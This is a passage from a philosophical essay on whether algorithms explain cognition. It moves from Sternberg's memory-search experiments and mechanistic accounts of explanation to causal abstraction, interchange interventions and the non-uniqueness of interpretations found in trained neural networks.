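The problem remains even though real comparisons vary in length. Suppose a serial comparison has the same chance of finishing at each instant, however long it has been running. In the parallel version, each of four comparisons has a quarter of that chance, so the chance that one of them finishes is the same as before. When one finishes, the other three share the full capacity, and so on until none are left. The two models then predict the same average time and the same spread of times around it.

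Townsend (1971), in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*, worked out when serial and parallel models can and can't be told apart. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recounts how he and Dirk Vorberg later proved that wide classes of these models are equivalent. A rising straight line therefore shows that capacity is limited, but not why. A flat line, however, is good evidence that people are working on all the items at once.

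Many psychologists nevertheless kept treating straight lines as evidence of serial search. Some appealed to simplicity, but Townsend replies that simplicity is hard to measure and that a serial model isn't always the simpler one. For example, with practice, response times in some tasks become almost independent of the number of items. It may be simpler to assume that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a serial process has turned into a parallel one. *Set size slope still does not distinguish parallel from serial search* (2017) makes the same criticism of research on visual search, more than 40 years after the flaw became known.

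Townsend also stresses that two machines with the same response times may still work differently. The models' predictions are equivalent for one type of experiment, so a different experiment might distinguish them.

### Tests that can separate them

One way to distinguish serial from parallel search is to slow down individual comparisons. Suppose someone has to make two comparisons of 40 milliseconds each, and an experimenter can make either of them 20 milliseconds longer. In a serial search, the total is 80 milliseconds with no delay, 100 if one comparison is slow and 120 if both are, because the delays add up. In a parallel search that waits for both comparisons to finish, the total is 40 milliseconds with no delay and 60 if one or both are slow, because the delays overlap. Variable comparison times complicate the calculation, but the contrast remains, and it doesn't depend on how capacity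 changes with the length of the list.

Another test shows people only targets and lets them answer as soon as they find one. Serial search predicts that adding targets won't change response times, while many parallel models predict faster answers. A second test limits viewing time. If search is serial, five items shown together for 200 milliseconds get only about 40 milliseconds each, so people should do much better when each item is shown alone for 200 milliseconds. Townsend reports that results from both methods have mostly favoured parallel processing, though these were tests of vision rather than memory.

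A test of whether a search is serial or parallel also has to account for several other properties. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, warn that researchers have often confused the serial-parallel question with when the search stops, whether the comparisons influence one another, and how capacity changes with the number of items. Snodgrass and Townsend (1980), in *Comparing parallel and serial models*, reported two experiments that included memory search. Contrary to Sternberg's conclusion, the results supported searches that stop once they find the target.

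In 2004 Townsend and Mario Fifić applied the slowing test to Sternberg's memory task. Five people memorised two made-up words and then saw a third, the test word. To slow a comparison, the experimenters chose a memorised word that sounded like the test word. Throughout the experiment, one person's times fitted serial search and another's fitted parallel search. The other three seemed to search serially when the test word came after 0.7 seconds and in parallel when it came after 2 seconds. If Townsend and Fifić had averaged everyone's times, they would have concluded that search is serial.

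Results from five people and two-word lists are weak evidence for a general theory. Fific, Van Til and colleagues have since run replication studies, described in *Diagnosing Short-term Memory Scanning Using The Systems Factorial Technology*. In a related recognition task, Howard, Eidels and colleagues (2020) found that most people searched in parallel but a reliable minority searched serially. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* reports that Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that serial exhaustive search, his original account, was still the best explanation. He argued in part that some critics had used procedures that differ from his in important ways.

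Serial and parallel search may not be different algorithms. By Moschovakis's reasoning about mergesort, an exhaustive search that compares the test digit with every item could be one algorithm with a serial and a parallel implementation. A search that stops at the first match would be a different procedure, but whether the search does stop there is also unsettled.

The dispute at least shows that an explanation can leave out neurons and still make testable claims. Psychologists discovered that Sternberg's straight line was weaker evidence than it seemed, and designed better tests, without looking inside a brain. But the slowing test assumes that a similar-sounding word slows its own comparison and not the other, which psychologists can check only indirectly from response times. If they knew which parts of the brain made each comparison, they could try to slow one comparison directly.

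## The view that an algorithm explains only as part of a mechanism

Philosophers known as the new mechanists hold that an account of memory search explains a person's response times only if something in that person's brain really makes the comparisons it describes. Until psychologists find out which parts do this, and how, the account is at best the outline of an explanation.

### Predicting and explaining

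Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, begins with models that predict well and explain nothing. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre):

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3 this gives 3645.6 × 9/5, or about 6562, the wavelength in angstroms of hydrogen's red line. Larger values of n give other lines, but the formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths. Similarly, the Tinkertoy machine that Marr described can play tic-tac-toe, but nobody thinks its blueprint explains how people play.

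Craver argues that the difference matters because explanations give us more control. If we know why a pattern holds, we can work out when it will stop holding. To show what happens without this knowledge, Craver cites an experiment by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap. Only three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap harmlessly on top, those three kept using the far end. They had apparently learned a rule that fitted what they had seen, without learning how the tube worked.

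Craver has in mind constitutive explanations, which explain what a system does by the properties and activities of its parts. One way they can fall short is by leaving things out. A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts and activities but has gaps, which scientists often cover with words like "encode" or "process". Craver doesn't mind these words as placeholders, but thinks they do harm when people forget that they stand for something unknown.

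The other way to fall short is to describe the wrong mechanism. Craver calls a loosely constrained guess about the mechanism a "how-possibly" model, and an accurate description of it a "how-actually" model. For example, we can multiply using two sticks marked in logarithmic scales. Laying the length for 2 end to end with the length for 3 gives the length for 6, because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. This gives the right answers, but most people don't multiply that way. Likewise, double-first is only a possible procedure for an add-first box. Craver complains that Cummins sometimes writes as if any series of steps from input to output would explain an ability.

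### Equations that fit a nerve cell

Craver's main case is a model that won its makers a Nobel Prize. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse in a nerve cell, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. During the pulse the voltage across the cell's membrane jumps from about −65 millivolts to about +35 and falls back, as sodium and potassium ions flow through the membrane. The equations give the sodium current as

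G × m³h × (V − V_Na)

Here G is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium, and V − V_Na is the difference between the membrane's voltage and the voltage at which there is no net flow of sodium. Both m and h vary between 0 and 1 with voltage and time. If m is 0.9 and h is 0.5, then m³h = 0.729 × 0.5, so the conductance is about 36% of its maximum.

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the success of their equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind for the term m³h. In that mechanism, current flows when three particles have moved into place, each with probability m, and a fourth particle that can block the current is out of the way, with probability h. They wrote that very different equations would probably have predicted the cell's behaviour equally well. They had used two variables for sodium because the curves were easier to fit with two than with one.

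Craver concludes that the equations describe how the membrane's conductance changes without explaining why. It took a long time for Bertil Hille and others to work out the explanation, which is that ions pass through channels, proteins with gates that open and close. Between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at biophysics meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications.

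Hodgkin and Huxley knew that ions crossing the membrane produced the pulse, and Craver accepts that this gave them a partial explanation. Parts of m³h also turned out to correspond roughly to features of real channels, which Craver attributes to luck. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned about m and h, as Townsend did about response times, that a procedure can fit the data very closely without being the one the system uses.

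### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this lesson into a general test, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. A model in cognitive or systems neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it meets two conditions:

- The model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon.
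- The dependencies among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

Suppose someone explains a box's behaviour by the procedure "add 1, then double". The first condition of 3M requires something in the box to correspond to the intermediate result. The second requires that raising this intermediate result by 3 raises the output by 6. Divisive normalisation doesn't meet 3M's requirement as long as nobody knows what does the dividing, and Chirimuuta uses it to argue against 3M.

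In *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Ross says that Kaplan and Craver also claim that models explain more as they include more relevant detail. But Craver thinks a complete description of a mechanism would be unwieldy and teach people nothing, which is also the usual complaint about a neural network's trace. How much detail we need depends on the question, but Craver thinks that whether a given detail bears on that question is an objective fact.

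In *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, Kaplan (2011) applies the same standard to computational models. He argues that they explain a phenomenon to the extent that they describe the mechanism responsible for it, and otherwise only describe or predict it.

### Functional analyses as mechanism sketches

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that the functional analyses Cummins defended are sketches of mechanisms. Suppose a psychologist draws a diagram to explain how we recognise faces, and one box in it represents the storage of faces we have already seen. The diagram leaves out what does the storing. If neuroscientists find that part of the fusiform face area does it, they can fill in the box, and once they have filled in every box, the analysis is a full mechanistic explanation. Piccinini and Craver also hold that a simpler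 ability helps explain a larger one only if particular components, or arrangements of them, have that simpler ability. Otherwise the psychologist has cut the larger ability into arbitrary pieces.

Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation, that this kind is mechanistic, and that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory as it stands. Someone could accept the first two and still deny that psychologists' explanations are defective.

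*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* raises doubts about even the first claim for some analyses. When we explain how someone follows a recipe by saying that she can read and can recognise the ingredients, we ascribe these simpler abilities to her, not to her parts. A mechanistic explanation ascribes abilities to parts, so it isn't obvious that adding detail to an explanation like this one would make it mechanistic. The paper treats Piccinini and Craver's view of box diagrams more favourably, but objects that they mostly give reasons why psychologists ought to fill in the boxes, which doesn't show that psychologists who draw boxes are already sketching mechanisms.

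A reader of *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post in which Piccinini announced a draft of the argument, raised another difficulty. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had modelled how people solve puzzles in which letters stand for the digits of a sum. The reader said that their model predicted what people would do with about 90% accuracy, and that this would be a remarkable accident if the model explained nothing. Mechanists can reply that Balmer's formula also predicts very well. But Newell and Simon's model, unlike Balmer's formula, describes steps between the puzzle and the answer, so it is at least a claim about how people get there.

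### Computers as mechanisms

Mechanists also need to say what makes something a computer, since a meteorologist's program computes and a storm doesn't. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings according to a general rule. A later version, quoted in *Review of Physical Computation*, drops the reference to strings and defines physical computation as a mechanism's manipulation of a "medium-independent vehicle" according to a rule. A vehicle, such as a voltage, is medium-independent if the rule depends only on differences between its states and not on what it is made of. A storm has parts and activities, but manipulating such vehicles isn't its function.

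On this account, a computer is made of processors and memory units, which are made of registers and circuits, and so on down to logic gates, which combine ones and zeros. We can explain how a gate works in terms of voltages, but that explanation no longer describes computation. This suggests a way to decide which operations count as single steps. Pylyshyn looked for operations that beliefs can't alter, while a mechanist can look for what the smallest parts that still compute do. For a laptop this is easier than Pylyshyn's test, because engineers designed the gates, but nobody has a comparable parts list for the brain.

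Miłkowski (2011) defends a similar view against David Chalmers, who holds that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Chalmers describes every computation in one format, as a machine whose overall state is a list of the states of its parts. Miłkowski largely agrees with this analysis but thinks Chalmers pays too little attention to what cognitive scientists claim brains implement.

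### Can something independent of its medium be a mechanism?

A description of a mechanism describes its physical parts, while the same computation can be performed in silicon and in neurons. In *A problem for the mechanistic account of computation*, Haimovici (2013) argues that this creates a dilemma. If we identify computations by their functional role alone, a computational explanation is a mechanism sketch, which mechanists themselves consider incomplete and weak. If we identify computations partly by physical structure, the explanation may be complete, but two physically different systems can no longer perform the same computation.

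Piccinini replies that even a medium-independent description constrains the medium. A light switch with two positions can't store a decimal digit, because that takes ten distinguishable states. Critics answer that this constraint is too weak. Any functional analysis rules out materials that can't perform the function, so if this is enough to make an explanation mechanistic, the mechanists no longer disagree with Cummins. The critics seem right. A mechanist can still accept the first half of the dilemma and say that computational explanations are incomplete, as Piccinini and Craver's argument about sketches implies.

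Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir raise a different problem in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*. A mechanistic explanation explains a whole by its parts, but implementation is a mapping from physical states to computational ones, not a relation between parts and wholes. Suppose a logic gate treats any voltage from 0 to 5 volts as a 0 and any from 5 to 10 volts as a 1. The voltages implement the digits but aren't parts of them. So there seem to be two hierarchies, one of computations made of smaller computations and one of physical things made of smaller physical things, and it isn't clear how they fit together.

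Their example from neuroscience is Q-learning, an algorithm for learning which action pays best. Suppose someone plays two slot machines and currently values the first at 2 coins. It pays 5, so the prediction error is 5 − 2 = 3. The algorithm adds a fraction of the error to the old value. If that fraction is 0.1, the new value is 2.3. A second module then chooses a machine at random, but favours the one with the higher value:

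P(first) = e^(βV₁) / (e^(βV₁) + e^(βV₂))

β controls how strongly the player favours the better machine. If β is 1 and the second machine's value is 1.3, the player chooses the first machine 73% of the time. Occasionally choosing the worse machine lets the player find out whether its value was too low.

Neuroscientists have matched each of these quantities to part of the brain. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to carry the prediction error, the striatum the values, and the pallidum the choice. The striatum sends signals to the pallidum, as expected if the choice depends on the values. The match isn't settled, though, because other experiments link choosing to the upper (dorsal) part of the striatum and updating to the lower (ventral) part. That division is closer to a rival algorithm in which the choosing module receives only the prediction error.

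Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider two ways of relating the hierarchies. The first merges them, so that each level includes both a computation and the physical parts that implement it. This suits the view that computational explanations are sketches, but if the computation only partially describes the parts, it becomes redundant once we have described them fully. The second, which Cummins might prefer, keeps the hierarchies separate and connects them by implementation. Their levels then needn't correspond, and steps at one level of the algorithm might depend on physical processes at several levels. Both fit the Q-learning research, but Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir think scientists don't treat their computational models as mere sketches. *No computation without implementation?* defends the merged hierarchy against their criticisms, but suggests that it may have a different problem.

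Miłkowski offers mechanists a more modest position. His chapter *Limits of Computational Explanation of Cognition* argues that explanations of thinking need information-processing mechanisms, but that computation leaves some aspects of thinking unexplained, which other kinds of explanation must cover. He says this means giving up the idea that thinking is independent of how the brain implements it. Timing is one reason to give it up. Sternberg's algorithm can't explain why each digit adds 38 milliseconds and not 5, because that depends on whatever makes the comparisons.

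### Studying trained networks like organisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex neural networks as biologists study organisms, because training gives a network an organisation that nobody designed. They borrow three activities from the life sciences. Researchers break an ability down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part that might perform it, which could be a single unit or a pattern spread over many (localisation), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

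Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They note that ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. When researchers looked inside the model, they found units that responded to both images and written text, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other labels.

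In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) finds all three activities in a 2021 study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI identified a group of units that detect curves, worked out how they did it, and then built the same procedure into a new network from scratch. Recomposition is a demanding test of whether researchers understand a procedure well enough to make it work. By itself, though, it shows only that the procedure could detect curves, just as logarithmic sticks show one way to multiply. Researchers need evidence from the original network to show that it uses the same procedure.

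*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains why that evidence should come from interventions. Researchers often train a small program, a probe, to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does nothing with that word. To find out whether an activation matters, we have to change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes.

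They also warn against what they call the "Re-description Fallacy", which is trying to settle what a language model can do by pointing out that it only predicts the next piece of text, or only multiplies matrices. Both descriptions are true of any such model, so we can't use them to work out which procedure a particular model has learned.

Behaviour still matters on this view. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise interpretability researchers for contrasting their work too sharply with behavioural testing. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so researchers first have to find out exactly what the network does, including where it fails. Behaviour can also suggest which mechanism to look for. If a network's wrong sums are usually off by exactly ten or a hundred, researchers have reason to look for a part that handles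 carrying.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that each network has one correct decomposition. Many researchers decompose networks with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express activations as a list of separate features. Depending on the settings, one feature may split into several finer ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose the right list. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing the decomposition that best suits the purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, since biologists also move between organs, cells and molecules depending on the question.

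This is sensible advice, but it weakens an apparent advantage of mechanism, that looking at the parts would identify a single algorithm. If a network has several good decompositions, several algorithms may satisfy 3M, just as a program that subtracts repeatedly runs two versions of Euclid's algorithm. Looking at the parts can still rule out false algorithms.

### One memory search, two verdicts

Suppose Sternberg was right that a woman in his experiment compares the test digit with every digit on her list before she answers. She memorises five digits and takes 590 milliseconds to say that the test digit was among them. Why is she no faster than when the test digit is not on the list?

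In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) reports the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro's view that the algorithm fully explains the response times in Sternberg's memory experiment. On this view, participants compare the test item with every item on the memorized list, whether or not they find a match, and naming the brain areas involved would add nothing to the explanation. Piccinini and Craver would call the same explanation a sketch, because "compare" stands for a process that nobody has described.

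Rumana thinks both sides can be right, because they may be answering different questions. We need to mention little besides the poison to explain why Socrates died rather than lived, but to explain the event of his death we need everything that made a difference to it. Similarly, the algorithm is enough to explain why "yes" was no faster than "no", but a full explanation of this one response, including why it took 590 milliseconds, has to include the brain. This seems a fair answer to whether omitted detail is a defect, but it leaves open whether the steps must correspond to anything in particular in the brain.

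Suppose neuroscientists now record the woman's brain during the search. They find one continuous process that lasts 38 milliseconds longer for each extra digit, and nothing starts or stops between digits. A mechanist would have to conclude that she doesn't make five comparisons, and that Sternberg's algorithm is a merely possible procedure that happens to match her response times. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that models can meet the standards for good explanations without being mechanistic. Someone who takes that view could keep the algorithm as long as it correctly predicted the effects of changing the task. Pylyshyn also thought psychologists could do without neuroscience, but he would find it harder to keep the algorithm because he required a model to go through the same steps as the person.

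The two views also lead us to expect different experiments to work. On both views, a sixth digit should add about 38 milliseconds. But suppose a brief magnetic pulse could stop the search after two comparisons. If the comparisons are separate events in the brain, the woman should still do well when the test digit matches one of the first two she checked, and have to guess about the other three. If the search is one continuous process, the pulse might affect all five digits equally. A mechanist would count an equal effect against Sternberg's algorithm, while a defender of autonomy could say the algorithm was never meant to predict the effects of such pulses.

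## The view that an algorithm must match the system's causal structure

Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement doesn't specify which correspondences between an algorithm and a system count. If we may pair variables with physical states however we like, the requirement excludes very little. Two philosophers had already argued that a rock or a wall runs any program if any pairing is allowed.

### Rocks and walls

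By 1988 Putnam had come to think that claims about functional organisation, like his own about octopuses and people, were empty, because every ordinary object has every functional organisation of a certain simple kind. For example, a machine with two states might go through the sequence A, B, A, B. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over four minutes the rock is in a different physical state each minute. If "A" means its state in the first or third minute, and "B" its state in the second or fourth, then the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Defining "A" and "B" differently would give it any other sequence just as easily.

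In 1992 John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He argued that it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. If Putnam and Searle are right, finding that a brain runs some algorithm does not distinguish it from the skull around it, which runs the same algorithm.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A machine that alternates must be one that *would* go to B whenever it was in A, including on occasions that never came up. Chalmers found even this requirement too weak for machines without inputs, since any object containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put could satisfy it. He blamed the practice of treating a machine's whole state as one unstructured item. In his combinatorial state automata, each state is a list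 of values, such as (1, 0), and a rule specifies how each value depends on the others and on any input.

Suppose a machine has two binary values that swap at every step. An object implements this machine only if it has two separate parts and, from any of the four starting combinations, changing either part would change the other at the next step. A rock is very unlikely to have parts connected like this.

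### What has to match

Geiger and colleagues agree with Chalmers that implementing an algorithm means mirroring its causal structure, and they use the mathematics of causation to define this mirroring. They treat both the algorithm and the system as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the variables that influence it. To run the model, we set the inputs and use the rules to compute the other values in order. To intervene, we replace a variable's rule with a fixed value and run the model again.

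Let L be a detailed model of the system and H a model of the algorithm. We need a map τ that turns values in L into values in H, and a map ω that turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the system, let it run and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The two results have to agree, so the algorithm must correctly predict what happens with interventions as well as without them.

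This condition alone doesn't locate the algorithm's variables in the system, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, locates them by assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own group of system variables. The groups can't overlap, but some system variables may belong to no group.

Testing whether an algorithm matches a system's causal structure requires interventions, because different causal structures can produce the same observations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives an example with images of three handwritten digits in red or green ink. A network reduces each digit to one bit and computes its output from the three bits. In every image the observer sees, the ink is red exactly when the digit is large, so the observer can't tell a bit that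 tracks colour from one that tracks size. For any abstraction the observer proposes, some network fits all the observations, yet the proposal mispredicts at least 36% of the interventions on it, and collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought. A participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, either matching or differing. The answer is yes if neither pair matches, and no if only the first does. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, and pigeons have not. Trained neural networks have also succeeded, although some researchers had thought that the task required a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalise on it.

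The obvious algorithm makes three comparisons. B₁ is 1 if the first two objects match and 0 if they don't. B₂ is defined the same way for the second two. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, then two layers of four units, then one output. The first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

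so h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the first two inputs match, and one of them is 1 otherwise. The second layer computes

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

and the output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

We read y = 0 as "yes, the same relation" and anything above 0 as "no".

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". The algorithm also outputs "no", since the first pair matches and the second doesn't.

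To test whether h₁ and h₂ have the causal role of B₁, we run the network on an input that begins (0, 1), which gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. We put these two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) and leave h₃ and h₄ unchanged. The first layer is now (0, 1, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, so the output is 0 and the answer changes to "yes". This matches the algorithm's prediction, since changing B₁ from 1 to 0 makes it equal to B₂, which changes C from 0 to 1.

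Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. One successful swap proves little, but this network is small enough to check them all. The second layer depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each of these sums is 0 or 1. If the sums are equal, y is 0, and if they differ, y is 0.01. These cases cover every possible swap, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. The last two weights have to be negative for this to work. If they were +0.99, the output would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network's answer would wrongly be "no".

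The match holds only for values that some input produces. If we set h₁ and h₂ to 0.5 each in the run on (1, 1, 0, 1), their sum is 1 and the network answers "yes". We might expect "no", because equal values in this network normally mean that the first pair matches. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving such values out of the mapping.

### Re-describing a layer

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because each unit usually helps represent several quantities at once. Suppose an algorithm uses two quantities, p and q, and a network has one unit holding p + q and another holding p − q. If p is 3 and q is 1, the units hold 4 and 2. Half their sum is p and half their difference is q, so we can describe the layer by p and q without losing information. To set p to 5, we change the description from (3, 1) to (5, 1) and convert it back into activations, which gives 6 and 4.

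An invertible re-description of this kind is an alignment map, which Geiger and colleagues call a translation. They hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permissible re-description of the system.

Researchers usually train the map with a procedure called distributed alignment search. They first decide how many of the new coordinates should stand for each of the algorithm's variables. Then they run the network on pairs of inputs, swap the chosen coordinates from one run into the other, and adjust the map until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. Finally, they test the map on pairs held back from training. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

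Geiger and others applied this method to a network trained for the same-or-different task. They had not found the three-comparison algorithm by looking for groups of units, but they found it after rotating the space of a layer's activations. A rotation only mildly redescribes the activations, so it seems natural to say that the network had learned the algorithm.

Other re-descriptions are less convincing. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. It has a part D₁ that is 1 if the first pair matches, a part D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and an output that copies D₂. No other part uses D₁. But we can replace D₂ in our description with a variable that is 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. This variable is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so under this description the circuit has B₁, B₂ and C, and implements the three-comparison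 algorithm.

To intervene on B₁ in this circuit and set it to 0, we have to set D₁ to 0 and rebuild D₂ so that it ignores the first pair and is 1 when the second pair differs. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really make three comparisons, and that we added the missing one ourselves.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is completely general. If alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

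- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- From every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
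- The network solves the task.

They also proved that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, satisfy the second condition with probability 1 before training, if we ignore how real computers round numbers.

Two inputs to the same-or-different task show how the proof works. In input P, only the first pair matches. In input Q, neither pair matches. The alignment map re-describes P's activations in some layer as (7, 7) and Q's as (9, 9), and gives every other input its own number in the same way. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read B₁ from the first coordinate alone, where 7 means the first pair matches and 9 means it doesn't.

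Swapping Q's first coordinate into P's run gives (9, 7). No input produces this combination, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. With B₁ changed to 0 and B₂ still 0, the algorithm answers "yes", so we let (9, 7) stand for some activations that lead the rest of the network to answer "yes", which the third condition guarantees exist. We can do the same for every other swap without running out, because the swaps can be listed one by one, while the activations leading to any given answer are too numerous to list.

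A map built like this contains the algorithm's answers, as a lookup table does. The network contributes little more than a distinct label for each input and a way of producing each answer. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because the mapping respects interventions on separate variables, a requirement that was supposed to prevent rocks from counting as implementations of algorithms.

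### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps. In their version of the same-or-different task, each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the units as they are, one that rotates the layer, and one that re-describes the layer using a second, invertible neural network.

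With rotations, the three-comparison algorithm fitted the first layers much better than the third, as Geiger and others had found. This difference had seemed to show where the network keeps its variables, but it disappeared with the non-linear maps, which made the algorithm fit every layer almost perfectly. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on a task where guessing is right about half the time.

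For one algorithm, however, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object and then works out the answer from the copy and the other three objects in a single step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to learn it, because the network seems to keep the information about the first object.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The models were four sizes of Pythia, a family of research language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on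 untrained models of every size, whose weights were random.

These models violate the theorem's fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. The theorem needs this condition because an abstraction also has to agree with the network when nobody intervenes. Interchange-intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap, in which activations pass through the alignment map on their way to the output, so a powerful enough map can do the task itself. But when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other versions of the largest model, they failed to align one of them, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

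In a third task, the network had to decide whether the statement "(X and Y) or (Y and Z)" was true, where X, Y and Z each stand for the claim that two objects match. There are two obvious algorithms for this. One evaluates each bracketed part and combines the results. The other evaluates the equivalent statement "Y and (X or Z)". Rotations fitted the second algorithm better, especially in later layers, but non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly.

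### Many algorithms in one small network

Researchers can find too many algorithms even when the maps are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, we can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. We can also check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The network was small enough for them to try every possibility of certain kinds.

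They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because they did not consider gates spread over several units.

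They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might implement it. They tried only two of 56 formulas for XOR and found 159 places where interchange interventions gave perfect results, including at least one for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, but didn't make the explanation unique. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

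As we saw, one program can run several algorithms at different levels of detail, as when repeated subtraction also finds a remainder. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed, and their explanations still conflict over which gates the network uses or where it uses them.

The paper mentions two responses. A pragmatist could accept all the explanations, since each can be used to predict the network's behaviour and to change it. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants a single explanation needs a stricter test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't seem to be enough, because simplicity did not identify a single explanation in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it used one more unit.

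### Allowing only linear maps

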